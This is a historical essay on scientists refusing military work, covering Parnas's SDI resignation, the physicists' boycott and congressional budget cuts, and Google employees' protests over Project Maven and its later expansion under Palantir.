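Parnas limited himself to the technical question. SDIO appointed him on 5 June 1985 to a panel on the computers that would manage a missile battle. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had never objected to defence research. After the panel's first meeting he spent two weeks writing papers on the problem, and on 28 June he resigned. He was the first scientist hired by SDIO known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

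He published the eight essays that went with his letter as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). They begin with why software is unreliable. In most older kinds of engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the result, so engineers can calculate how a design will behave between tested points. A program can behave quite differently after a tiny change, and it has far too many possible states to test them all. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, releasing a program when they are finding new faults slowly enough and fixing the rest as users run into them.

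Parnas argued that nobody could do this with SDI. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but the Soviet Union could change the characteristics of both on the day of the attack, so the programmers would not know what to write. They could not test the software under realistic conditions without a nuclear war, and they would have no time to repair it during a war that might last half an hour. Programmers routinely repaired ordinary military software in the field. The Navy flew them out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

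Engineers can sometimes design software that keeps working when parts of a system fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where the likely failures were predictable, rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold for a system under attack.

He then considered techniques that might have made the project feasible. Better software engineering helped most when its users had already built something similar, but nobody had built a system like this. The rule-based artificial intelligence of the time copied human experts, but he doubted that any human could reliably pick out warheads in flight. Mathematicians could prove only small programs correct, usually ones well under 500 lines. That limit reflected the tools of 1985, but he also had an objection that did not depend on them. A proof only shows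 that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a specification they trusted for this system. He wrote that even if he were given the job and unlimited resources, he "could not do it."

James Offutt, the SDIO official who received Parnas's letter, conceded that current programming methods would probably not be reliable enough. But he told the New York Times that SDI was a research programme and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). Simulation was the most direct answer to Parnas, but its programmers would have had to guess the same Soviet tactics as the programmers of the software it tested.

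John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in his July 1985 draft *Computing for SDI* (SAILDART) that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. He may well have been right, but a verified program could still have been wrong about the decoys.

At a Senate hearing that December, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the American telephone network, which was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas replied that people used the telephone network constantly and that no enemy was trying to make it fail (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Another witness, Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel Parnas had left, suspected that critics were stressing software because progress in sensors and other technology had undercut their earlier objections, though that would not resolve the software problem.

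Contrary to Parnas, the panel concluded in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (Eastport Study Group, 1986) that the necessary computing and software were within reach. One member, the Caltech computer scientist Charles Seitz, had defended this view against Parnas in a debate at MIT, arguing that a hierarchy of separate modules would make the system easier to build reliably. Bowyer, who later designed a university course around the debate, gives a simplified version in which Parnas says the system can't be tested and Seitz replies that it can be built. He thinks Parnas's argument was essentially correct and that Seitz did not refute it.

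I would not take this as a case against every missile defence.

Nobody could have relied on the software in advance, as Parnas himself concluded in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986). This matters most if the aim is to stop relying on deterrence. A defence that might stop some missiles, and so make an attacker less sure of success, could still have been worth something to a government that kept its own missiles. Bowyer also treats whether trustworthy software is possible and whether to pursue the programme as separate questions.

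### Does someone who knows this have to refuse?

In his resignation letter, which survives in the Reagan Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)*, Parnas followed his technical argument with a personal one. He did not believe that more work by the panel would be useful, and he could not "in good conscience, accept further payment for useless effort". Reagan had asked scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Parnas thought they had a duty to tell him and the public that they had "no technological magic" that would do it. He sent a copy of the letter to the president's science adviser.

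Parnas also warned SDIO that it would struggle to find unbiased advice, because many experts saw the programme as a "pot of gold" and others enjoyed the puzzles whether or not the work produced anything useful. He admitted that he liked both money and technical challenges. Stanford's *Obligations*, a teaching page on the case, lists the guidelines he later offered to professionals, which include making sure they are solving a real problem and not just pleasing their superiors.

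Some of Parnas's critics thought he had been hasty, since the panel existed to explore problems and try to solve them. A member who shared his doubts could have stayed and put them in the report. The professional codes that Bowyer discusses are clearer about reporting concerns than about resigning. Under one of them, software engineers should report promptly to a client or employer if they think a project is likely to fail, which Parnas did. His case for resigning also rested on his belief that the panel's work was useless, and a colleague who agreed with him about the software could have disagreed about that.

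The argument is also harder to apply to a professor who used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals. That work might be useful even if the shield never worked, and several people told Parnas that the programme should continue for the sake of such research. He asked whether it was honest to take money that the public was spending because of a hope the researchers did not share, but he left the question open, saying he was no expert on moral questions. He was surer that SDIO was a bad judge of research because it was so busy promoting the programme. He argued that a better-qualified body should fund any good research, without pretending that anyone could build the shield.

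By 1987 Parnas sounded more political. He told Peace Magazine that SDI would encourage the building of more nuclear weapons, and that he wanted no more contracts with the American military. He still did not rule out working on weapons, because he thought refusing could in some circumstances leave the world to "its worst enemies".

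## Did the boycott change the Star Wars programme?

On 29 October 1987 a spokesman for SDIO told the journalist Steve Nadis that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact" and that the office had plenty of capable people. When Nadis asked whether it was settling for less capable people, the spokesman replied that they were getting into hypotheticals. Nadis thought the evidence contradicted the spokesman, and his article in Science for the People carried the line "How scientists are stopping SDI". SDIO had a programme to protect and Nadis sympathised with the boycott, so both judgements are weak evidence without figures.

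### Did SDIO run short of scientists?

Universities took far more SDI money after the pledge began than before. In the same issue of the magazine, Robert Krinsky, who helped to run a disarmament group, put the total at $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987, all in 1982 dollars. The large increase from 1985 to 1986 came while the organisers were collecting most of their signatures. Refusals may have contributed to the fall in 1987, but Krinsky does not suggest this, and Congress had just given SDIO much less money than the office had planned for.

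SDIO and the rest of the Pentagon were also paying for a growing share of all physics research, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* (1986). Signers could accept other Pentagon money without breaking their pledge, and many physicists had made no pledge. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, finds that few scientists expected SDI to work, but many took its money anyway and continued their research. Charles reported that J. R. Shealy at Cornell was still using SDI money for his work on semiconductor crystals in 1988.

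Most of the programme would have carried on even if every professor in the country had refused. Universities got only about 5 per cent of SDI's budget in 1986, allowing for inflation. The main contractors included the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos and companies such as Lockheed and General Electric. Simon Worden of SDIO similarly said that very little SDI research was basic, but this was partly because of how the Pentagon classified it. Krinsky notes that the Pentagon counted everything James Ionson's office gave to universities as advanced development, which presumably included work as basic as Shealy's.

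The boycott may still have kept some unusually good scientists from working for SDIO. Ionson's original orders were to involve "the most brilliant minds in our country", and Nadis took his later remark about second-rate scientists as a sign that he had lowered his standards. Ronald Probstein, a missile expert at MIT, refused SDI money even though other funding was scarce. James Melcher, who had circulated the pledge among MIT's engineers, said that ten years earlier his colleagues had swapped ideas about alternative energy in the corridors, but that nobody wanted to talk about how to fix SDI. Melcher's account is a campaigner's impression, and nobody seems to have compared the research SDIO got with what the refusers might have done.

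The programme suffered delays, but they have explanations other than a shortage of physicists. SDIO had spent only 2.5 per cent of its $1.4 billion by the end of February 1985, five months into the fiscal year and before the pledge existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*. Over the next two years, its managers shelved space-based lasers and scaled back work on electromagnetic guns. Physics Today's *SDI*, a progress report from January 1987, attributed the limits on several technologies to budget cuts. After interviewing more than 75 people working on SDI, aides to three Democratic senators blamed technical failures.

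### How much did Congress cut?

Every year, Congress gave SDI less than the president asked for. The table uses figures published by the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), SDIO's eventual successor, for the Pentagon's part of the programme. They are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Each fiscal year begins on 1 October of the year before.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted | Cut to the request | Change from the year before |
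|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Scribner wrote in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* (1987) that Congress had cut the 1987 SDI request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. These figures aren't comparable, because only the second includes money for the Department of Energy. Physics Today, which included that money in both figures, reported that Reagan requested $5.4 billion and Congress granted $3.5 billion, about two-thirds of the request.

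The programme's budget kept growing until fiscal 1991, more than five years after the pledge began. The Pentagon had $1.0 billion for this work in 1984, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and the budget had quadrupled by 1990. The increase was smaller than inflation only in 1989. Even after cutting the request for 1987, Congress gave missile defence about $1 billion more than the two departments had planned to request for that year before Reagan's speech. Fisher (1989), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* that committees were again drastically cutting the programme, but the sum Congress finally granted that year was the largest SDI had ever received.

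Congress's cuts to SDI budget requests are a poor measure of the scientists' influence, because their size depends on how much the administration asked for. For 1987, the administration requested over 70 per cent more than Congress had granted the year before. When it asked for less in 1989, the cut halved, even though physicists were no more supportive of SDI than before.

The early cuts also came too soon for the boycott to have caused them. Congress made the first one in 1984. In April 1985, a month before Gronlund and Wright started work, Representative Norman Dicks was already arguing that SDI's unspent money made it a prime target for cuts to reduce the deficit. That October, with the pledge on more than 40 campuses, a House panel voted for $2.5 billion of the $3.7 billion Reagan had sought, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for 'Star Wars' Research*. But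 the House had chosen the same figure earlier that year, when it authorised the programme.

The boycott is more likely to have affected the 1987 budget. On 12 August 1986 the House voted 239 to 176 to cut the Pentagon's SDI authorisation from $3.4 billion to $2.85 billion (Voteview, *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 739*). The share of the request that Congress finally granted fell from about three-quarters to two-thirds. That drop is the best evidence in the budget figures that the boycott had an effect, but it could have had several other causes.

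### What officials and congressional aides said

General James Abrahamson, SDIO's director, gave the campaigners more credit than his spokesman did. In the autumn of 1985 he said that only a few "sincere diehards" still opposed SDI, but a year later he told an interviewer that he was disappointed and that his side was "losing a little bit". He said that the opponents were signing people up and that this was "having a lot of impact".

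He had no wish to flatter the boycott, so this is the most valuable statement on record. But he had just failed to get a third of his budget request, and might have preferred to blame an organised campaign rather than his programme's results. He may also have been thinking of the laboratory scientists' letter to Congress, which opponents were circulating by then. And he was worried about losing support, not staff, saying that many of the signers were "people that I would like very much to have in favor" of SDI.

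Congressional aides told Nadis much the same. One said that support for SDI in Congress was now very thin, and that a stream of scientific groups critical of the programme had influenced both Congress and the public. He could not say how much the boycott alone had done, "but it all adds up". According to Nadis, some aides called the boycott the biggest thing so far in the debate against Star Wars. A Senate aide preferred to consider the "sum total" of what scientists had said, including some who refused to work on SDI and others who worked on it but were worried. Nadis did not name these aides or give an example of a member of Congress who had changed a vote because of the pledge.

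Senator J. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat, came closest to crediting the boycott. He said that scientists "tore the veil of hype" from SDI, and that he knew of no recent programme that had provoked such an outpouring of concern from them. He and Senator Daniel Evans also sent every senator a note recommending the laboratory scientists' letter. In it, they pointed out that the signers would have found it far easier to sign nothing. So Johnston treated the signatures as more persuasive because signing could be risky. But the scientists' letter asked for a smaller programme and did not commit anyone to refuse work.

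In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, wrote that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology and that the administration was rushing towards a decision on development. Their argument was also closer to the laboratory scientists' letter than to the pledge.

Much of the technical evidence that reached Congress came from people who had not refused to work on SDI. In a March 1987 report based on interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers, Johnston and Senator William Proxmire concluded that a near-term defence would destroy at most 16 per cent of incoming Soviet warheads. That same month George Miller, who ran defence programmes at Livermore, testified that the Soviet Union could easily defeat anything the United States could deploy by the end of the century. Congress would have had fewer such witnesses if everyone with doubts had left.

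The boycott seems to have made less impression on the public. Gronlund spoke to almost 300 peace activists at a conference in Texas and found that fewer than half had heard of it. John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, complained that the administration's claims of success made the front page, while the scientists who debunked them got "page 270".

### Other reasons for the cuts

Congress was trying to save money across the whole budget. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law of 1985 had set limits on the federal deficit, and in March 1986 the Senate Budget Committee voted to take $25 billion off a defence request of $311.6 billion, as Physics Today reported. That was a cut of 8 per cent, but SDI lost a third of its request, so the deficit cannot be the whole explanation. Still, SDI was an obvious place to look for savings, because its share of the Pentagon's research and development money had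 risen from under 4 per cent in 1984 to almost 9 per cent in 1987, leaving less for other military projects.

Some members of Congress also had arms control reasons for withholding money from SDI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a small number of ground-based interceptors each. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have let it test space weapons based on new technology, such as lasers. Scribner lists anger at this reinterpretation among Congress's reasons for withholding money, along with SDI's declining technical credibility, but members could object to the new reading whether or not they thought the technology would work. By 1987 Congress was also trying to restrict SDI testing.

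The most authoritative technical criticism from physicists came from an APS panel that studied lasers and particle beams as weapons. The society had commissioned the study soon after Reagan's 1983 speech, so the study did not result from the boycott. In April 1987 the panel concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to find out whether such weapons could provide an effective defence. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the findings cast doubt on recent decisions to move quickly towards deploying a simple version of SDI. Supporters of the programme questioned whether the panel had interpreted its subject too broadly.

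The study probably did SDI's reputation a lot of harm, but it had no clear effect on the budget. It came out six months after Congress had passed the 1987 budget, and in the next budget SDI got a slightly larger share of its request. The retreat from exotic weapons was already under way when the study appeared. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination Star wars the strategic defense initiative*, by the end of 1986 most of the laser and beam projects had moved further from a usable design, and SDIO was turning to interceptor missiles.

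The elections of November 1986 also came too late for the 1987 budget. They replaced some of SDI's supporters with avowed opponents and gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Even so, the new Senate authorised $4.5 billion for 1988, up from the $3.9 billion the old one had authorised for 1987, and the House held the final figure down.

Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, give more weight to Reagan's own role. He had launched SDI without consulting his cabinet, congressional leaders or the usual experts, so it lacked the broad coalition that protects most large military programmes. As his popularity fell and his term neared its end, the people he had bypassed found SDI easier to attack.

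Soviet fear of SDI strengthened the case for funding it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Some analysts credited the programme with bringing the Soviet Union to the negotiating table, which gave even people who doubted the technology a reason to fund it. That reason was much weaker by the time Congress cut the budget from $4.0 billion to $2.9 billion for 1991, as the Cold War was ending. But Congress raised the budget to $4.1 billion the following year, so the end of the Cold War does not fully explain the changes in funding either.

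Bridger considers the number of scientists who openly opposed SDI unprecedented and significant, mainly as a stage in scientists' thinking about the ethics of weapons research. She also notes that thousands of others took the contracts. *The scientists' opposition to SDI*, a study of the same period, links scientists' technical doubts to a theory of arms control that depended on each side staying vulnerable to attack. If that is right, Congress could learn less from the refusals, because many of the signers would have opposed any large missile defence.

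Nobody can now tell how much of the cuts the boycott caused. In 1986 and 1987 members of Congress were hearing from the pledge's organisers, the laboratory scientists, their own staff and people worried about the deficit, and the pledge alone did not decide any vote. In March 1988 Reagan said that cuts by Congress had "set the program back one to two years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Demands That Congress Keep 'Star Wars' Alive*. He was campaigning for more money, so he had every reason to make the damage sound serious. His figure is therefore a rough upper limit on the delay, and the boycott can have caused only part of it.

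### Mathematicians, biologists and what the organisers did next

In 1988 the American Mathematical Society voted on SDI and military funding. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that about 7,000 members took part, almost twice as many as usually voted for the society's officers. Fifty-seven per cent backed a resolution refusing to lend SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy", which sounds very like the physicists' pledge. But the resolution was an institution's policy and not a collective refusal pledge, because it stopped anyone who represented the society from seeking SDI money but still let individual mathematicians take it.

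A broader resolution did better, with the mathematicians agreeing by two to one that military funding "may skew and ultimately injure mathematics" and urging members to try to increase the share of funding from non-military sources. The society's president, G. D. Mostow, attributed the vote to doubts about SDI's aims and worries about its cost, so the boycott may have had little to do with it. But professional societies had become much more willing to take sides. Bridger notes that in 1969 they had fought hard to avoid public statements about Vietnam.

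The biologists' pledge of 1987 has a clearer connection with the boycott. Leonard Minsky had raised the idea at a meeting with the SDI organisers the year before, and the pledge gathered several hundred signatures in its first two months. Its signers promised not to help "knowingly" with chemical and biological weapons. Jonathan King, the MIT biologist, wrote in Science for the People that hardly anyone would consciously choose to develop biological weapons. Instead, scientists took military money for harmless basic research, came to depend on it, and then found the military's needs influencing their choice of projects. The biologists' promise would largely miss this danger. The SDI pledge avoided the problem because it named the source of the money, which a scientist could easily check.

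Some people at Cornell wanted to go further. Tom Eisner, a biology professor, turned down a university grant for research with no military use because the money originally came from the Army. Students set up a group to tell graduating engineers about the companies interviewing them, and one student, Chris Moore, suggested a pledge against military funding in general. At the APS meeting in April 1986, Charles Schwartz of Berkeley called for physicists around the world to withdraw gradually from everything that contributed to the arms race. Physics Today described his audience's response as "more-or-less friendly tolerance". Neither proposal seems to have led to anything on the scale of the SDI boycott.

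By then the boycott was winding down. Michael Weissman, Kogut's fellow organiser at Illinois, said people got burned out and it was hard to find others to take over, "especially when you seem to have accomplished your goal". Wright found that most scientists went back to their classes and research once the issue was no longer urgent. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge in MIT's physics department, saw little point in continuing, because few people were left to sign and she did not want to harass those who had already said no. Nobody seems to have checked how many signers later turned down SDI money.

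The boycott had a lasting effect on Gronlund and Wright. Organising it showed them what scientists could contribute to public policy, according to Physics Today's profile of the couple. Gronlund decided before finishing her doctorate not to apply for ordinary physics jobs, and Wright retrained in arms control on a fellowship. In 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists hired them to share a position. They also helped turn a 1989 gathering in Moscow into an annual meeting for young scientists interested in arms control, which by 1999 drew people from Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

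In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Seeds of Science Advocacy* (2019), Wright said that refusing money was a strong enough statement to get into the press, which gave the organisers a forum to explain what was wrong with the programme. He did not say that the boycott had stopped SDI. Gronlund worked for the Union until 2020. She and Wright have since written for GovExec against putting interceptors in space for Golden Dome, the Pentagon's current missile defence project.

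## Why did Google give up Project Maven, and how long did the change last?

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. The first task was to apply computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to this footage. Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that more than 100 companies attended an industry event about the project that October. Google had already won work on the project in September, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a company in Virginia. The Intercept wrote that Google had used this arrangement to conceal its part in the project.

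Google's software was meant to detect vehicles and other objects in drone footage, track their movements and pass the results to the Defense Department. Google called the deal a test on unclassified images and said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". But when the Pentagon invited bids, it had said it wanted help interpreting the video to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State, according to The Intercept.

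Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), reporters later found that Google expected the contract to bring in $15 million and grow to as much as $250 million. The Intercept took the $250 million to be a yearly figure. Cloud executives also saw Maven as a way to win larger defence contracts. Some of their staff said internally that it was speeding up the security approvals Google needed for government work.

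Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing about the contract until questions began to spread on internal message boards in February 2018, five months after Google signed it. The press revealed the contract in March.

### Nine engineers refuse, and thousands sign

Early in 2018, nine software engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from others on a network. The feature would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, and the engineers weren't convinced that the company should help the government wage war. One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, but another said the engineers only got it scaled back.

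They promised nothing publicly and their names never became public, so their refusal wasn't a pledge in the usual sense. The air gap was not very difficult to build, and Bloomberg thought Google could easily find other engineers to do it. But colleagues who shared their views admired them as the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees described their boycott as a catalyst for the larger protests that followed.

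The best known of those protests was a petition to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Gizmodo printed in full. It made two demands:

1. Google should cancel Project Maven immediately.
2. Google should draft, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

The signers didn't promise to refuse work on Maven, or to leave if Pichai turned them down. They came closest to a threat when they predicted that the contract would irreparably damage Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent".

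The petition's signers also answered two defences of the contract. Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that once Google had delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. Others had pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work. The signers answered that Google had more to lose because billions of people used its products and trusted it with their data.

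### From the petition to the announcement

By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed, including dozens of senior engineers, according to The Washington Times (2018). The total later passed 4,000, or roughly 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff. Other technology workers started their own petition, aimed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.

Google kept the contract. On 8 May Pichai told its annual developers' conference that the company had to navigate advances in AI "carefully and deliberately". Six days later Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Some had ethical objections to the work, and others were angry about how little their managers had told them. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April after about seven years, complained that Google had not been clear about the contract or how the military was using Google's software. He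 said that leaders had once listened to employees who thought a decision was bad.

In mid-May, academics including Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani published a letter supporting the employees. More than 90 researchers had signed it when it came out, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By 1 June it had more than 700 signatures, and the count eventually passed 1,000.

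The letter, which Casilli (2018) reproduces in *An open letter to tell Google*, said more than the petition about where Maven might lead. People still reviewed what the software found, but the academics expected that commanders would be tempted to reduce that review as they came to trust the software. The Pentagon was already planning to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. The academics argued that it was a short step from there to drones that killed without human supervision.

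The academics asked Google to leave Maven, keep its users' personal data out of military operations, and promise not to take part in developing or using autonomous weapons. The last request used nearly the same words as a pledge that individual researchers would make that July. In the letter, the academics made no promises of their own, such as refusing Google's research money as the physicists had refused SDIO's.

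Greene told the cloud division's weekly meeting on Friday 1 June that Google would work on Maven until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019 and would not renew it. That afternoon the organisers sent the signers an email that began "Today was big", according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

The employees had won less than they had asked for, since Google was going to complete its existing Maven contract. Accounts also differed on what Greene had promised about future work. The organisers' email quoted her as saying that Google would not pursue similar Pentagon contracts, but The Intercept's sources said the company had not committed to forgoing other military AI work.

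### Which pressure counted?

According to three people who attended the meeting and spoke to Gizmodo, Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She said it had taken the contract when it was seeking military work more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes this account. Wakabayashi and Shane's New York Times article, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (2018), reported that the company hoped to head off a rebellion by its staff. It is unclear from either account which part of the backlash had worried executives most.

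The number of signatures cannot have been enough to make Google give up Project Maven. The petition had 3,100 signatures by early April, but Google did not give in for another eight weeks, during which only about 900 more employees signed. About 95 per cent of employees never did.

The dozen resignations made no practical difference to a corporate group with more than 70,000 staff. They may have mattered as a warning, because they were the first sign that some of Maven's opponents would leave. But in the week the resignations became public, Data Center Knowledge carried a report that the internal backlash had already prompted Pichai and his lieutenants to start drafting ethical principles for AI. Executives were looking for a way to end the dispute before they could have known whether more people would resign.

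Senior researchers could have done Google more harm by leaving, and some of them were uneasy. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, supported selling the defence industry services like Gmail but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. An AI laboratory owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, distanced itself from Maven. Senior researchers plausibly influenced Google's decision, but no public account documents this or says that Dean or anyone else of his rank threatened to resign.

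The leaks are better documented. On 31 May The Intercept published new details about the contract, which executives had played down as a $9 million deal. Greene announced the withdrawal the next morning. The timing suggests that the story hastened the announcement, but it can't have started the retreat, because Google had already been working on Pichai's principles for more than two weeks.

The risk of leaks that would embarrass the company affected what Greene was willing to tell her staff about Maven. In a note to them on 8 June, she admitted that she "did not always have accurate information" about the project and had given the wrong value for the contract. She regretted not correcting it earlier. She wrote that she would have done so in the past, but that in the "current climate of leaks" the correction would have got out and started another round of bad press.

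Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, puts more weight on the labour market. He draws on bargaining research, in which each side's power depends on how much it can harm the other if they fail to agree, and how well it can bear its own losses. AI specialists were strong on both counts because demand for them exceeded supply. Employers could not easily replace them, and they could find similarly paid work elsewhere. Even people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, said in 2019 that there weren't enough researchers to go around, so each of them had a lot of power.

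Belfield adds that Google was unusually vulnerable to public pressure because its business depended on people choosing to use its services. Palantir, a data analytics company, was less vulnerable because it relied on a few large clients. Google's employees were also in a weak position in some ways, since few belonged to a union and many had signed agreements that restricted what they could say, even after leaving.

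His theory fits Google in 2018, but he cites no evidence from inside the company that executives feared losing recruits. A shortage of workers also can't be the whole explanation. That June, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters against their companies' dealings with American police or immigration authorities. Many of them worked in the same tight labour market, yet Belfield counts campaigns against immigration contracts among those without a clear success. One difference may be that Maven was small and had an end date, so Google could drop it by letting the contract expire.

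Surprise probably helped the employees as well. Belfield suggests that management and the government had seen military AI as a matter between themselves and were unprepared for employees to have a say. Breisacher also thought his managers "weren't expecting it to be as controversial as it was".

Google most likely gave up Maven to end a dispute that was doing it more harm than the contract was worth. Bad publicity was a large part of that harm, and fear of losing staff was probably another. Google had enough people to do the work, but nine engineers had already refused an assignment, a dozen people had left, and executives could not be sure that the petition's signers would stay quiet.

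### What the AI principles ruled out

On 7 June 2018 Pichai published the principles he had been drafting. They ruled out work on weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas.

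This was narrower than the petition's second demand, which would have barred Google and its contractors from all warfare technology. The principles may not have ruled out Maven. Software that draws an analyst's attention to a truck could count as directly facilitating injury if the analyst then has the truck bombed, but Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to sort video, roughly what it had been saying since March. Castelino thought it unclear whether the principles would stop the company from taking similar projects.

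Still, the policy was more useful to the protesters than the end of one contract. In August 2018 the public learned that Google had been secretly working on a censored search engine for China, and its staff had to organise again. Two of them wrote that fighting each new project separately was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A general rule could in theory have spared them this, if someone enforced it. The Maven organisers had seen the problem of enforcement on the day they won, when they told the signers not to let the company cut them out of the principles' "governance mechanisms".

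### The $10 billion bid

In October 2018, days before bids were due, Google pulled out of the competition for JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion to run much of the Pentagon's cloud computing. GZERO Media treated the withdrawal as part of a pattern that had begun with Maven, and remarked that companies rarely pass up $10 billion of potential government business.

Even before the protests, however, analysts thought Google was unlikely to win the $10 billion contract, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. It also lacked security certificates that Amazon and Microsoft had. The protests made its position worse, and in April a senior defence official described the dissent inside Google as "baggage". Google gave up only a small chance of winning, so its expected loss was much less than $10 billion.

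The nine engineers may have had more influence over the air gap than over Maven. Bloomberg had reported in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without one. If the engineers did delay the feature, it is the clearest case in this episode of workers holding something up by refusing to build it. Any delay was temporary. When Google won a share of a group of Pentagon AI contracts in 2025, its offer included air-gapped systems authorised for top-secret data, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.

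### Maven without Google

Project Maven continued without Google. Google had never been its only contractor, and other technology giants had wanted the work Google got, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Another contractor, the New York company Clarifai, was developing tools to detect objects in aerial photographs. In January 2019, Clarifai employee Liz O'Sullivan wrote to the company's chief executive on behalf of a group of colleagues to ask how the technology would be used, according to Fortune (2019). She resigned in protest the same year.

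Palantir joined Maven shortly after Google withdrew and became its main industry partner. Its largest product for the programme, the Maven Smart System, does far more than label drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system that combines drone and satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a box. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result.

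Greene had told her staff that Google's technology would not launch weapons, and the petitioners had replied that the military could use it to help do so. The programme did move in the direction they warned of, and identifying an object and attacking it are now steps in the same software. A person still orders each strike, and there's no sign that anything Google wrote in 2018 survives in Palantir's system.

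Maven's contracts have also grown. The Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for Maven in 2024, and roughly $100 million more later that year, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million because it expected demand to surge, DefenseScoop reported in *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The original 2024 contract was more than 30 times the $15 million Google had first expected.

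In 2026 the United States used the Maven Smart System in its war with Iran. The system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the department to make the system a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. The department then asked Congress for $2.3 billion for it and a related battle-management platform in fiscal 2027.

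The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a Pentagon official told a conference it had over 100,000 by September. If the employees hoped to stop the military from using AI to find targets, they failed. Google's withdrawal may still have delayed the programme in 2019, but the programme's later size doesn't show whether it did.

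### The exclusions disappear

Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, according to TechRadar. Hassabis, who by then ran all of Google's main AI research, co-wrote the post announcing the change. The new principles no longer listed applications that Google would refuse. Instead, the company would judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

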